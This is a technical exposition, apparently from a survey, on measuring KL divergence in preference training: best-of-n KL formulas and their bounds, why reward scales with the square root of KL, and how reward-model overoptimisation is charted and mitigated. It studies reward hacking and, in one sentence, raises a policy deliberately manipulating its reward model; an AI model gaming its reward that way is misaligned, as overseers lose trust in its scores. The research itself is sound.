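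Some systems also clip the log-ratios, replacing values outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. With a limit of 10 nats, a log-ratio of 30 becomes 10. Tang and colleagues show that clipping reduces sampling noise but introduces an error that more data cannot remove. Clipping may help stabilise training, but KL measurements should use the unclipped log-ratios.

The direction of the KL should also be stated, because its name varies between papers. The opposite-direction KL is defined as an average over samples from the initial policy, but Schulman gives an unbiased estimator, r log r − (r − 1), that uses samples from the trained policy. In the two-answer example it averages 0.19 nats, the correct value. This estimator depends even more than k3 on rare samples with a large r, so drawing answers from the initial policy is usually more reliable.

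The checkpoint that counts as initial can change during a run. Liu and colleagues cite ProRL, a method for long reasoning training that periodically resets the reference policy to the current model. The logged KL falls to zero at each reset, although the model is as far from its starting point as before. The KL values from the periods between resets don't add up to the KL from the original checkpoint, so researchers have to keep that checkpoint and measure from it directly.

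### The formula for best-of-n

Measuring the KL of best-of-n by the same procedure would require the probability that best-of-n returns a given answer. That probability depends on how the answer's reward ranks among all the answers the initial policy could give. Researchers have instead relied on a formula that requires only n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation assumes that rewards vary continuously and that no two answers tie. Each answer's rank, u, is the share of the initial policy's answers that have a lower reward. An answer drawn from the initial policy is equally likely to have any rank, so the density of u is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1.

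Best-of-n keeps the highest of n ranks. The highest is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The ratio of the two densities is also n uⁿ⁻¹, and KL is the average of its logarithm over the answers that best-of-n returns:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × average of log u.

The quantity −log u exceeds a value t when u is below e⁻ᵗ, which has probability e⁻ⁿᵗ. So −log u has an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, and the average of log u is −1/n. Substituting this average gives the formula.

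| n | KL by the formula (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

For large n, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats of KL. The largest n that Gao and colleagues used, 60,000, therefore gives only 10 nats, and reaching 20 would take about 1.3 billion samples per answer. Reinforcement learning runs often reach KL values that best-of-n sampling can't practically match, so the two methods can be compared only at fairly low KL.

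### Why the formula is an upper bound

Stiennon et al., Gao et al. and many others treated the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2025) disproved this with a model that has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always gives the better answer, so its KL approaches log 2, or about 0.69 nats, and never exceeds it. The formula gives a value above 0.69 at n = 5 and grows without limit.

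The proof that the true KL never exceeds the formula uses the same ranks as the derivation. When the number of answers is finite, each one occupies an interval between 0 and 1 whose width is its probability under the initial policy. If the interval for an answer runs from a to b, best-of-n returns that answer with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. Best-of-n also makes higher ranks within an interval more likely than lower ones, and the formula includes this shift even though all those ranks stand for the same answer. Beirami and colleagues show that the amount this adds to the true KL for each interval is a KL divergence multiplied by a probability, so it can't be negative.

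Beirami and colleagues assume a finite number of answers, each with a different reward. Mroueh extends the bound to infinitely many answers and to rewards with ties. He also shows that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible answers, each answer has a different reward, and the rewards under the initial policy follow a continuous distribution without gaps. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum answer length can't meet these conditions exactly.

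The formula's error is often tiny. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the initial policy's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the formula is off by at most 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. Long, open-ended answers are usually much less probable than that. The formula fails on prompts with few plausible answers. Beirami and colleagues tested a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula's value was already well above the true KL at around n = 20.

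Ties have a similar effect even when the answers are long. Suppose a program marks each solution to a math problem as right or wrong, and best-of-n chooses at random among the right ones. If half of the initial policy's solutions are right, the KL can't exceed log 2, however many different solutions there are. The formula therefore gives a poor estimate of the KL for best-of-n with pass/fail rewards, unless n is much smaller than the number of attempts it usually takes to get a correct solution.

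Published charts that use the formula plot best-of-n at a higher KL than it really has, so its actual trade-off between reward and KL is at least as good as those charts show. This matters for comparisons with other methods because best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off.

### A closer estimate

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses one more piece of information, the initial policy's probability for the answer that best-of-n returned. Call this probability ε, and let p = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that this answer appears at least once in n draws. The estimate is

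p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) × ( log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ).

The expression treats the returned answer as the best one available and gives it a single interval of width ε, while keeping the continuous calculation for all other answers. When nε is small, the estimate is close to the old formula. When nε is large, it levels off at log(1/ε), the KL of a policy that always gives this answer. The researcher averages the estimate over several answers from best-of-n. For the model with two equally likely answers, the values are:

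| n | True KL | New estimate | Old formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 5.91 |

Beirami and colleagues prove that the new estimate never exceeds the old formula. They conjecture that its average is never lower than the true KL, and this held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. The estimate can vary widely if a rare answer with a very high reward appears in some sets of n draws but not in others.

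Both the formula and the new estimate apply to D(π||π0). Mroueh gives an upper bound of n − 1 − log n for the opposite direction, D(π0||π). This bound is 1.61 nats at n = 4 and 992 nats at n = 1,000, where best-of-n almost never returns the initial policy's low-reward answers.

### The win-rate ceiling

A win rate is easier to interpret than a KL value. It is the share of comparisons in which an answer from one policy has a higher reward than an answer from the other, with ties counting as half. Best-of-n can win at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons against the initial policy. Each comparison uses n + 1 draws from the initial policy, n for best-of-n and one to compare against. Without ties, each draw is equally likely to have the highest reward, so best-of-n loses with probability 1/(n + 1).

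Best-of-n's win rate against the initial policy is at most 80% at n = 4, 94% at n = 16 and 99.9% at n = 1,000. Ties lower it further. With two equally likely answers, it never exceeds 75%, because the initial policy also gives the better answer half the time, and a tie counts as half a win. These figures assume that the reward model that selected the answers also judges them. If people judged them instead, best-of-n could win much less often, especially at a large n, where selection favours answers that the reward model overrates.

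## Why reward rises with the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found a nearly straight line between reward and d in all their runs, at KL values typically below 100 nats. Their policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Some of the smaller policies became unstable, but the lines for different sizes were roughly parallel.

When reward rises linearly with d, the square root of KL, each equal gain in reward requires more KL than the last. If the first 9 nats raise the reward by 3 points, the next 3 points require another 27 nats.

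### The small-change argument

Bai and colleagues explain this relationship by treating the trained policy as the initial policy plus a small change. If the change doubles, the gain in reward doubles but KL quadruples, so reward rises in proportion to the square root of KL.

The claim about KL is a mathematical fact. Let δ(y) be the change in the probability of answer y. *AEM* (2026), a paper on training agents, gives the expansion

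D(π0 + δ || π0) = ½ × sum of δ(y)²/π0(y) + smaller terms.

The term proportional to δ is zero because it is the sum of all the changes in probability, and other answers lose whatever probability one answer gains. In the two-answer example, where the initial policy gives A 20% of the time, raising A to 21% produces a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. Raising it to 22% produces 0.0012 nats, about four times as much.

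The claim about reward is also sound, because average reward is the sum of each answer's probability times its reward and so changes in exact proportion to δ. The gain could be zero if the initial policy were already at a maximum of reward, but Bai and colleagues consider this unlikely because nobody had optimised that policy for reward. According to a formula in *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), a slight exponential tilt raises average reward by about σ²/λ, where σ² is the variance of the reward over the initial policy's answers, so the gain is zero only if all those answers have the same reward.

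The reward variance under the initial policy can still be very small, in which case the line of reward against the square root of KL is almost flat. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that as this variance goes to zero, so does the gradient of the training objective, which leaves the model's parameters close to their initial values.

The argument also assumes that the policy keeps moving in roughly the same direction, which Bai and colleagues don't state. If the policy began to change in ways that don't affect the reward model's output, KL would grow but reward would not.

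There is some evidence that training keeps to one direction. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of answers written by the base model. Over the course of reinforcement learning, a straight line typically explained about 80% of the variation in a token's log-probability. The fit stayed above 70% in all 13 combinations of model, data and algorithm tested, and the pattern held at a tenfold higher learning rate. These runs rewarded answers that a program could check, so they are only indirect evidence about learned reward models. A fit of 80% also allows for some change in direction during training.

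### Whether tens of nats can be a small change

For whole answers, the small-change approximation can't explain why reward rises in a straight line with the square root of KL up to tens of nats. At a KL of 10 nats, the first term of the expansion is at least 11,000 nats for any policy, because it is never less than half of e^KL − 1. The approximation is therefore wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, so Bai and colleagues can't be right to infer from the straight line that most of preference training stays in the region where it works.

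The inference is more plausible if the change is spread over many separate choices within an answer. Suppose an answer involves 100 independent choices, each with a good and a bad option. The initial policy picks the good option half the time, and each good option adds one point of reward. Training raises the probability of picking the good option by the same amount for every choice.

| Share of good options | Gain in reward | KL (nats) | d | Gain per unit of d |
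|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 2.0 | 1.42 | 7.0 |
| 70% | 20 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 40 | 36.8 | 6.07 | 6.6 |
| 100% | 50 | 69.3 | 8.33 | 6.0 |

The last column would be constant if the line were perfectly straight. It falls by only about 6% between 2 and 37 nats. At 37 nats, an answer from the trained policy is typically e^37 times as probable as it was under the initial policy, but the small-change argument still holds because each individual choice has changed only moderately.

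Real training seems to spread the change less evenly across tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared models' next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed 0.69 nats. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions in a model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% in a model trained more conservatively. The change was concentrated at the remaining positions, especially near the start of the answer.

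A long answer can still contain dozens of such positions, so its KL may be spread over many choices, but the change at each is large, as in the lower rows of the table, where the line starts to bend. Training against a learned reward model may distribute the change differently, since a reward for tone or style can affect nearly every sentence.

### An exact case: normally distributed rewards

If the initial policy's rewards follow a normal distribution, the square-root law is exact at every KL. Let the rewards for a prompt have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Exponential tilting multiplies the density at each reward r by exp(r/λ), which adds r/λ to the exponent of the normal curve:

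−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) + r/λ = −(r − μ − σ²/λ)²/(2σ²) + a constant.

The right-hand side describes another normal curve with the same standard deviation and a mean higher by σ²/λ. This shift is the gain in reward.

To find the KL, start from the log-ratio of the tilted policy to the initial one, which is r/λ − log Z. For normal rewards, log Z is μ/λ + σ²/(2λ²), by a standard formula that *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) also uses. The tilted policy's average reward is μ + σ²/λ, so the average log-ratio is

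KL = (μ + σ²/λ)/λ − μ/λ − σ²/(2λ²) = σ²/(2λ²).

Combining this with the gain of σ²/λ eliminates λ:

gain = σ√(2KL).

The same result follows from the KL between two normal distributions of equal variance, which is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this formula is exact for shifts of any size. With σ = 1, the formula gives the following values.

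| λ | KL (nats) | Gain | Initial answers that beat the tilted policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 0.003% |

The penalty coefficient λ is also the rate at which reward rises with KL at the optimum. At 8 nats, where λ is 0.25, one more nat raises reward by about 0.24 units.

For rewards that are not normal, the law still holds near the start, where the gain is about σ²/λ and KL is about σ²/(2λ²) whatever the shape of the distribution. The shape matters more farther out. At 50 nats the formula gives a gain of 10 standard deviations, which about one in 10²³ of the initial policy's answers would reach if rewards were normal. No feasible sample could show whether the distribution is still normal there. The normal case therefore shows that a straight line is possible at a high KL, but it doesn't prove that normal rewards are why Bai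 and colleagues saw one.

### A ceiling on reward at each KL

The same formula also limits what any policy can gain, provided that very high and very low rewards are rare enough under the initial policy. A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number t,

average of exp(t(r − μ)) under π0 ≤ exp(t²σ²/2).

A normal distribution satisfies this with equality when σ is its standard deviation. For other distributions, the smallest σ that works can be larger than the standard deviation but never smaller.

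The proof starts from the exact solution of the training objective, which implies that average reward minus λ times KL never exceeds λ log Z. Writing t for 1/λ and subtracting the initial average μ from every reward gives

gain ≤ KL/t + (1/t) × log( average of exp(t(r − μ)) under π0 ).

This is the entropy inequality, and it holds for every policy and every positive t. If the reward is sub-Gaussian, the last term is at most tσ²/2, so

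gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

Since t can take any positive value, the best choice is the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. That value is √(2KL)/σ. It makes both terms equal to σ√(KL/2), and therefore

gain ≤ σ√(2KL).

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this argument as a step in deriving a limit that also depends on the amount of preference data. Mroueh had already derived the upper bound in 2024, and he stresses that a better training algorithm can't exceed it. In his version, average reward can't fall by more than σ√(2KL) either.

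Rewards that stay within a fixed range are sub-Gaussian, with a parameter σ of at most half the width of the range. In the two-answer example, A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, so σ is at most 0.5. The smallest σ that satisfies the definition is about 0.465, which is larger than the standard deviation of 0.4.

| Trained policy's probability of A | KL (nats) | Gain | 0.4 × √(2KL) | Ceiling, 0.465 × √(2KL) |
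|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The policy reaches the true ceiling when it gives A 80% of the time. The policy exceeds the value in the fourth column in every row, so real policies could pass a ceiling calculated with the standard deviation instead of the sub-Gaussian parameter.

Best-of-n sampling comes close to the ceiling when rewards are normal. With σ = 1, the highest of 16 rewards is on average 1.77 above the mean. The KL of best-of-16 is 1.84 nats, which gives a ceiling of 1.92, so the method reaches 92% of the ceiling. The gain is 1.03 against a ceiling of 1.13 at n = 4, and 3.24 against 3.44 at n = 1,000. With normal rewards, plotting the best-of-n gain against d therefore also gives a nearly straight line. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) extends this kind of limit to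 a softer version of the method, which chooses at random among the n answers but favours those with higher rewards.

When policies answer many prompts, σ has to measure the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the model writes, and training can't exploit those differences because it doesn't change the prompts. A standard deviation calculated over answers to all prompts would include those differences and make the ceiling too high.

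### What heavier tails change

If the initial policy produces exceptionally good answers more often than a normal distribution would, reward can rise faster than the square root of KL. Mroueh proves a ceiling for sub-gamma rewards, whose tails can be as heavy as those of an exponential distribution:

gain ≤ σ√(2KL) + c × KL,

where c is larger for heavier tails. At a high KL the second term dominates, and the ceiling becomes nearly a straight line against KL itself.

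When rewards follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 gains 2.38 on average, compared with 1.77 for normal rewards. This is above the sub-Gaussian ceiling of 1.92. Tilting the exponential distribution reaches a gain of 4 at 2.4 nats, while normal rewards require 8 nats.

Mroueh suggests that developers could raise the ceiling on reward by starting from a reference model whose rewards have heavier tails. A model that occasionally writes an outstanding answer would need little KL divergence to improve. But this assumes that high scores reflect good answers, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that heavy-tailed errors in the reward can produce very high scores without any real improvement.

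Bounded rewards have the opposite effect. Pass/fail rewards can't rise above a perfect score, so the line must eventually flatten, and how soon depends on the initial success rate. If A starts at 80% in the two-answer example, the largest possible gain is 0.2, which the policy reaches at 0.22 nats. At that KL, the normal formula with a standard deviation of 0.4 would predict a gain of 0.27.

### Why a run can fall short of the ceiling

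The ceiling is the most reward a policy could gain at a given KL. Its proof doesn't depend on how the policy was found, so it can't be used to predict how close a particular run will come.

A run gains less reward than its KL allows when some of that KL comes from changes that don't affect reward. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase KL without raising either proxy or gold reward. Suppose that training makes a model begin every answer with a phrase that the initial policy used once in 1,000 answers. If the phrase doesn't affect the reward model's score, the policy has moved 6.9 nats without gaining any reward. In general, sequence KL is the sum of the KL between the two distributions of reward and the average KL among answers that have the same reward. Only the first part can increase the average reward. Exponential tilting keeps the second part at zero because it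 multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor.

Even the first part can include some KL that doesn't raise the average reward. With normal rewards and σ = 1, tilting raises the average by 2 units at a KL of 2 nats. A policy with the same average gain but half the original standard deviation has a KL of 2.32 nats. The extra 0.32 nats come from making the answers more uniform in quality, not better on average. Mroueh derives tighter limits for policies like this one by accounting for the tails of both the trained and initial policies' reward distributions.

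Uneven training across prompts has a larger effect. In the earlier example of a model with a KL of 40 nats on 5% of prompts and 0.1 on the rest, the average is 2.1 nats. If σ is 1 for every prompt, a policy with this average KL on every prompt could gain up to 2.05 units of reward. The uneven policy can gain at most 0.87, because most of its KL is on a few prompts and the maximum gain on each prompt grows only with the square root of that prompt's KL.

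A straight line on a plot of reward against √KL is no evidence that training was efficient. If a quarter of a run's KL always comes from raising reward efficiently and the rest comes from irrelevant changes, the reward gain is σ√(2 × KL/4), which is half the ceiling at every KL and still plots as a straight line. To judge efficiency, a researcher would have to estimate σ from the initial policy's answers and compare the line's slope with σ√2.

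### Evidence against a straight line

Gao and colleagues also saw proxy reward rise roughly linearly with d, but with a bend at low KL and occasional outliers among very small reward models and data sets. They tried to find a formula for the proxy scores of both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, but none was satisfactory. The best-of-n scores looked straight on the chart, but their slope fell slightly as d increased, and a straight line fitted them poorly. The curved formulas they used for gold reward, when fitted to proxy scores at low KL, predicted scores that were too low at higher KL.

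They concluded that proxy reward has a large linear component but varies too much for a linear regression to predict it well beyond the fitted range. An estimate of the KL needed for a given reward can therefore be reasonable within the observed range but is unreliable beyond it.

The position of the bend is also a problem for the small-change argument, which works best at the lowest KL, so the line should be straightest there. Gao and colleagues instead found a bend near the start and roughly linear growth later. Bai and colleagues mostly made the policy larger along with the reward model, while Gao and colleagues kept the policy's size fixed, but this difference doesn't obviously explain the bend.

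The shape of the initial reward distribution might explain the falling slope. For normal rewards, the best-of-n gain per unit of d rises slightly, from 1.29 at n = 4 to 1.33 at n = 1,000. A falling slope suggests that the proxy rewards had a thinner upper tail than a normal distribution, or a longer lower one. The initial policy may have produced some very bad answers that were easy to avoid and few very good ones to replace them. Early selection would then bring quick gains by removing the bad answers, and later gains would be slower. Repeated answers could also contribute, because they make the standard formula overstate the KL of best-of-n, which stretches the right-hand side of the chart.

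### The conjectures of Bai and colleagues

Bai and colleagues asked whether preference training teaches a model new skills or focuses it on some of the behaviours it already has. They called the question "subtle, perhaps ill-defined" and suggested that the linear region might be where training focuses the model on existing behaviours. Part of their reason was that results from Stiennon and colleagues show a similar square-root relation for the best k of N samples, whose KL is log(N/k). Selecting among samples can only reweight existing behaviour, so Bai and colleagues thought that training with a similar curve might also be mainly reweighting.

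The shape of the curve is a poor test of this. Exponential tilting only reweights the initial policy's answers, yet it gives a straight line only when rewards are normally distributed. With exponential rewards the curve bends upwards, and with pass/fail rewards it flattens. A run can also stay on the line while producing answers the initial policy would never write in practice, as in the normal case at 50 nats. Gao and colleagues' results further weaken the comparison with sampling, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward.

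*Sparse but Critical* offers more direct evidence for reweighting. At the token positions where reinforcement learning substantially changed a model's predictions, it mostly moved probability among tokens that were already candidates and seldom introduced new ones. Inserting a small share of the trained model's token choices into the base model's answers during generation progressively recovered the accuracy gains. Inserting a similarly small share of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers brought accuracy back down to the base level.

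Familiar tokens can still form an unfamiliar answer. If training makes each of 20 choices ten times as likely, the full sequence becomes 10²⁰ times as likely. The initial policy could have written it, but in practice no one would ever have seen it do so. Whether that counts as a new skill depends on how rare a behaviour must be before people call it new, and neither KL nor the straight line determines that threshold.

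Their second conjecture, that the line might be an upper bound on reward at each KL, is close to what Mroueh later proved. The proven bound also rises with the square root of KL when rewards are sub-Gaussian, but it is a different line from the one on the training chart. Its slope depends on the spread of rewards under the initial policy, while the observed slope also depends on how efficiently the run used its KL. A better method can therefore rise above the observed line, as best-of-n does in Gao and colleagues' experiments. When rewards have heavier tails, the bound is no longer a straight line in the square root of KL.

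Bai and colleagues also suggested extending the relation by replacing √KL with a length in Fisher geometry. This length is the sum of a policy's small steps, each measured by the first term of the KL expansion. For normal rewards, the path that the policy follows as λ falls has a length of exactly √(2KL), so the law stays the same. But the shortest route through the space of all possible policies is never longer than about 3.14, so reward could not stay proportional to its length at high KL, where reward keeps growing. The extension can work only if researchers measure the path the policy took, which requires saving checkpoints during training.

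## How overoptimisation is charted against KL

Proxy reward can keep rising with KL after the answers have stopped improving, so researchers need a second score that training doesn't optimise to chart overoptimisation. They have obtained this score from a reward model fitted to separate data, a larger reward model used in place of human raters, and GPT-4 used as a judge.

### The split-data test

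Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They optimised policies against the "train" model and checked them with the "test" model, much as researchers in supervised learning check for overfitting by testing a model on held-out data. Because reward models have no common zero, the team subtracted each model's average score on a fixed set of several thousand samples from that model's scores.

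The gap that opened between the two scores after about 150,000 training samples means the train model overestimated the policy's progress. The answers weren't necessarily getting worse.

The experiment also varied the size of the reward models. In one set of runs, all seven policies trained against the largest reward model, with 52 billion parameters. In another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes then scored every policy. Policies trained against the smaller reward models eventually scored poorly with the 52-billion-parameter test model. Larger test models also separated strong policies from weak ones more sharply. Bai and colleagues conclude from this that larger reward models are more robust. The poor results of training against small reward models are more direct evidence, because a model can rank ordinary answers well and still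 be easy to exploit.

The test can only detect errors that the two reward models don't share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. If labellers tended to favour long answers, both models would learn that preference from their halves of the data, and their scores would agree while the policy exploited it. The gap between the scores therefore probably understates overoptimisation. Crowdworkers who compared snapshots from different points in training rated the later ones much higher, but their ratings didn't match the reward models' predictions.

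Lambert still uses this experiment to illustrate overoptimisation, which he considers unavoidable when the reward is a learned model.

### A reward model in place of people

Fitting a curve takes many measurements, and human comparisons are too expensive to supply them all. Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a reward model, which they called the gold model:

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
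2. The gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, scored both answers. The higher-scoring answer always counted as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the team held back 10,000 for validation.
3. The team trained proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000.
4. They optimised the policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and measured the gold score as KL increased.

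They excluded two even smaller proxies that could barely distinguish the better answer from the worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes this design as widely used in overoptimisation research and adopts it with a gold model based on Llama 3 8B and 30,000 relabelled comparisons.

One riddle from the paper, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how the two scores can disagree. A proxy with 12 million parameters selected from the policy's answers.

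| n | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy stopped selecting the right answer as soon as the sample contained another answer it scored higher. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge. Gold scores vary like this on single questions, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

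### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues tried many formulas and settled on one for each method. With d as the square root of KL and the initial policy's gold reward set to zero, the gold reward is

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The researchers fit the positive coefficients α and β to the data separately for each method. In both formulas, reward rises to a peak and then falls without limit.

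The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with a reward of α²/(4β).

A chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but this is the peak's position on the horizontal axis. The score returns to zero at twice the peak's d, which is four times its KL.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

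d = exp(α/β − 1), with a reward of βd.

The reward returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the peak's d and about 7.4 times its KL.

As an invented example for reinforcement learning, let α = 1 and β = 0.4. Then α/β is 2.5, and the reward peaks at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.48, which is a KL of about 20 nats. The reward at the peak is 0.4 × 4.48, or about 1.8.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
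|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 8.94 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

The curve is flat near its peak. The policy keeps more than 90% of the best reward anywhere between 10 and 40 nats, so a team that stops at half or twice the ideal KL loses little. But the position of the peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises its height by a quarter. A small error in estimating β therefore causes a large error in the estimated ideal KL.

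The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later theoretical work found this rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods related to best-of-n. But some flaws in a proxy only slow the rise in gold reward, so the fall can't be inevitable for every kind of flaw.

### What α and β measure

Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification, which divides the law into several separate effects.

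The simplest effect, regressional Goodhart, comes from random noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances:

gain in gold reward = gain in proxy reward × gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance).

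If the noise variance is a third of the gold variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.75 points of gold reward, so gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d, and Gao and colleagues take the difference between its slope and α as the amount of this shortfall, which is called regressional Goodhart.

A fall in gold reward needs a different cause. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which a relation that held in the reward model's training data breaks down outside it, and they attribute most of β to this effect. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy trained against it will eventually write answers that are far too long. In their experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in proportion to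 the logarithm of its number of parameters. They interpret this as a sign that larger reward models are more robust, which agrees with Bai and colleagues' split-data test.

The interpretation of α works better for best-of-n, where α is the curve's initial slope. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the reward at a KL of one nat, because log d is zero there, so its value depends on the unit of KL. Measuring KL in bits changes the ratio α/β in the invented example from 2.5 to 2.68, although the curve is the same. Gao and colleagues also found that they could use the same α for reinforcement learning against proxies of every size. If α measured losses to noise, one might expect it to improve with a larger and more accurate proxy.

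Neither coefficient accounts for a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones.

### The forecast and the failure near zero

The strongest evidence for the best-of-n formula is how well it predicted gold scores outside the range used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, then tested it in an experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The extrapolation was smaller than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d, the square root of the KL divergence, rose only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

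The researchers tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to the low-KL part of each run and comparing its predictions with the rest. This is weaker evidence than a prediction of unseen data, because they had already seen the complete curves when they chose the formula.

The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right near zero. Its slope, α − β − β log d, grows without limit as d shrinks, so the first tiny movement away from the initial policy would bring reward at an infinite rate. This conflicts with the ceiling of σ√(2KL) that applies to sub-Gaussian rewards. If σ is 1, the invented curve with α = 1 and β = 0.4 is above the ceiling at any KL below about 0.13 nats. Gao and colleagues point out the infinite slope themselves, and tried two alternatives without this flaw:

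- d(α − β log(1 + d)) has a slope of α at the start, but it predicted rewards at higher KL substantially worse.
- d(α − βd^γ) has an additional coefficient, γ, and the best fits made γ small.

As γ approaches zero, with α and β adjusted to match, the power of d in the second alternative becomes a logarithm, which gives the reinforcement learning formula. Setting γ = 1 gives the best-of-n formula. The two curves therefore belong to one family, and the reinforcement learning curve bends more gently. The formulas summarise data within a range of KL, and no theory requires those exact shapes.

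### Fresh reward models

If a policy fails because it has moved beyond its reward model's training data, a natural remedy is to collect new comparisons on its latest answers and train a new reward model. Bai and colleagues did this with crowdworkers about once a week. They believed their reward models were unreliable at high scores because the training data included few high-scoring answers, and the updated policies supplied more of them.

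Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k rounds, each with a fresh reward model and each covering d/k. One round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and adding up k of them gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the reward from a single long round. In the invented example, one round to a KL of 20 nats raises the reward by 1.8, while four rounds ending at the same KL would raise it by 4.3.

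The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so that each new reward model is as hard to exploit from the new starting point as the original was from the old one. It also assumes that d adds up across rounds, which requires the policy to keep moving in about the same direction. Each of the four rounds covers a d of 1.12, or 1.26 nats. The total KL is 20 nats if all four rounds move the policy in the same direction, but only about 5 if their directions are unrelated.

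Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. The ceiling on reward shows roughly where it must fail. With σ = 1, no policy at 20 nats can gain more than about 6.3, but the formula predicts more than that with 13 or more rounds. Each round would then be so short that the single-round curve is itself above the ceiling.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and trained with PPO for 6,000 steps. After one round, gold reward collapsed once KL passed about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank with each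 round, but most variants gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained in all variants.

The best variant trained each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the supervised model every time. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes, did much worse. They overoptimised in the early rounds and could not recover, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

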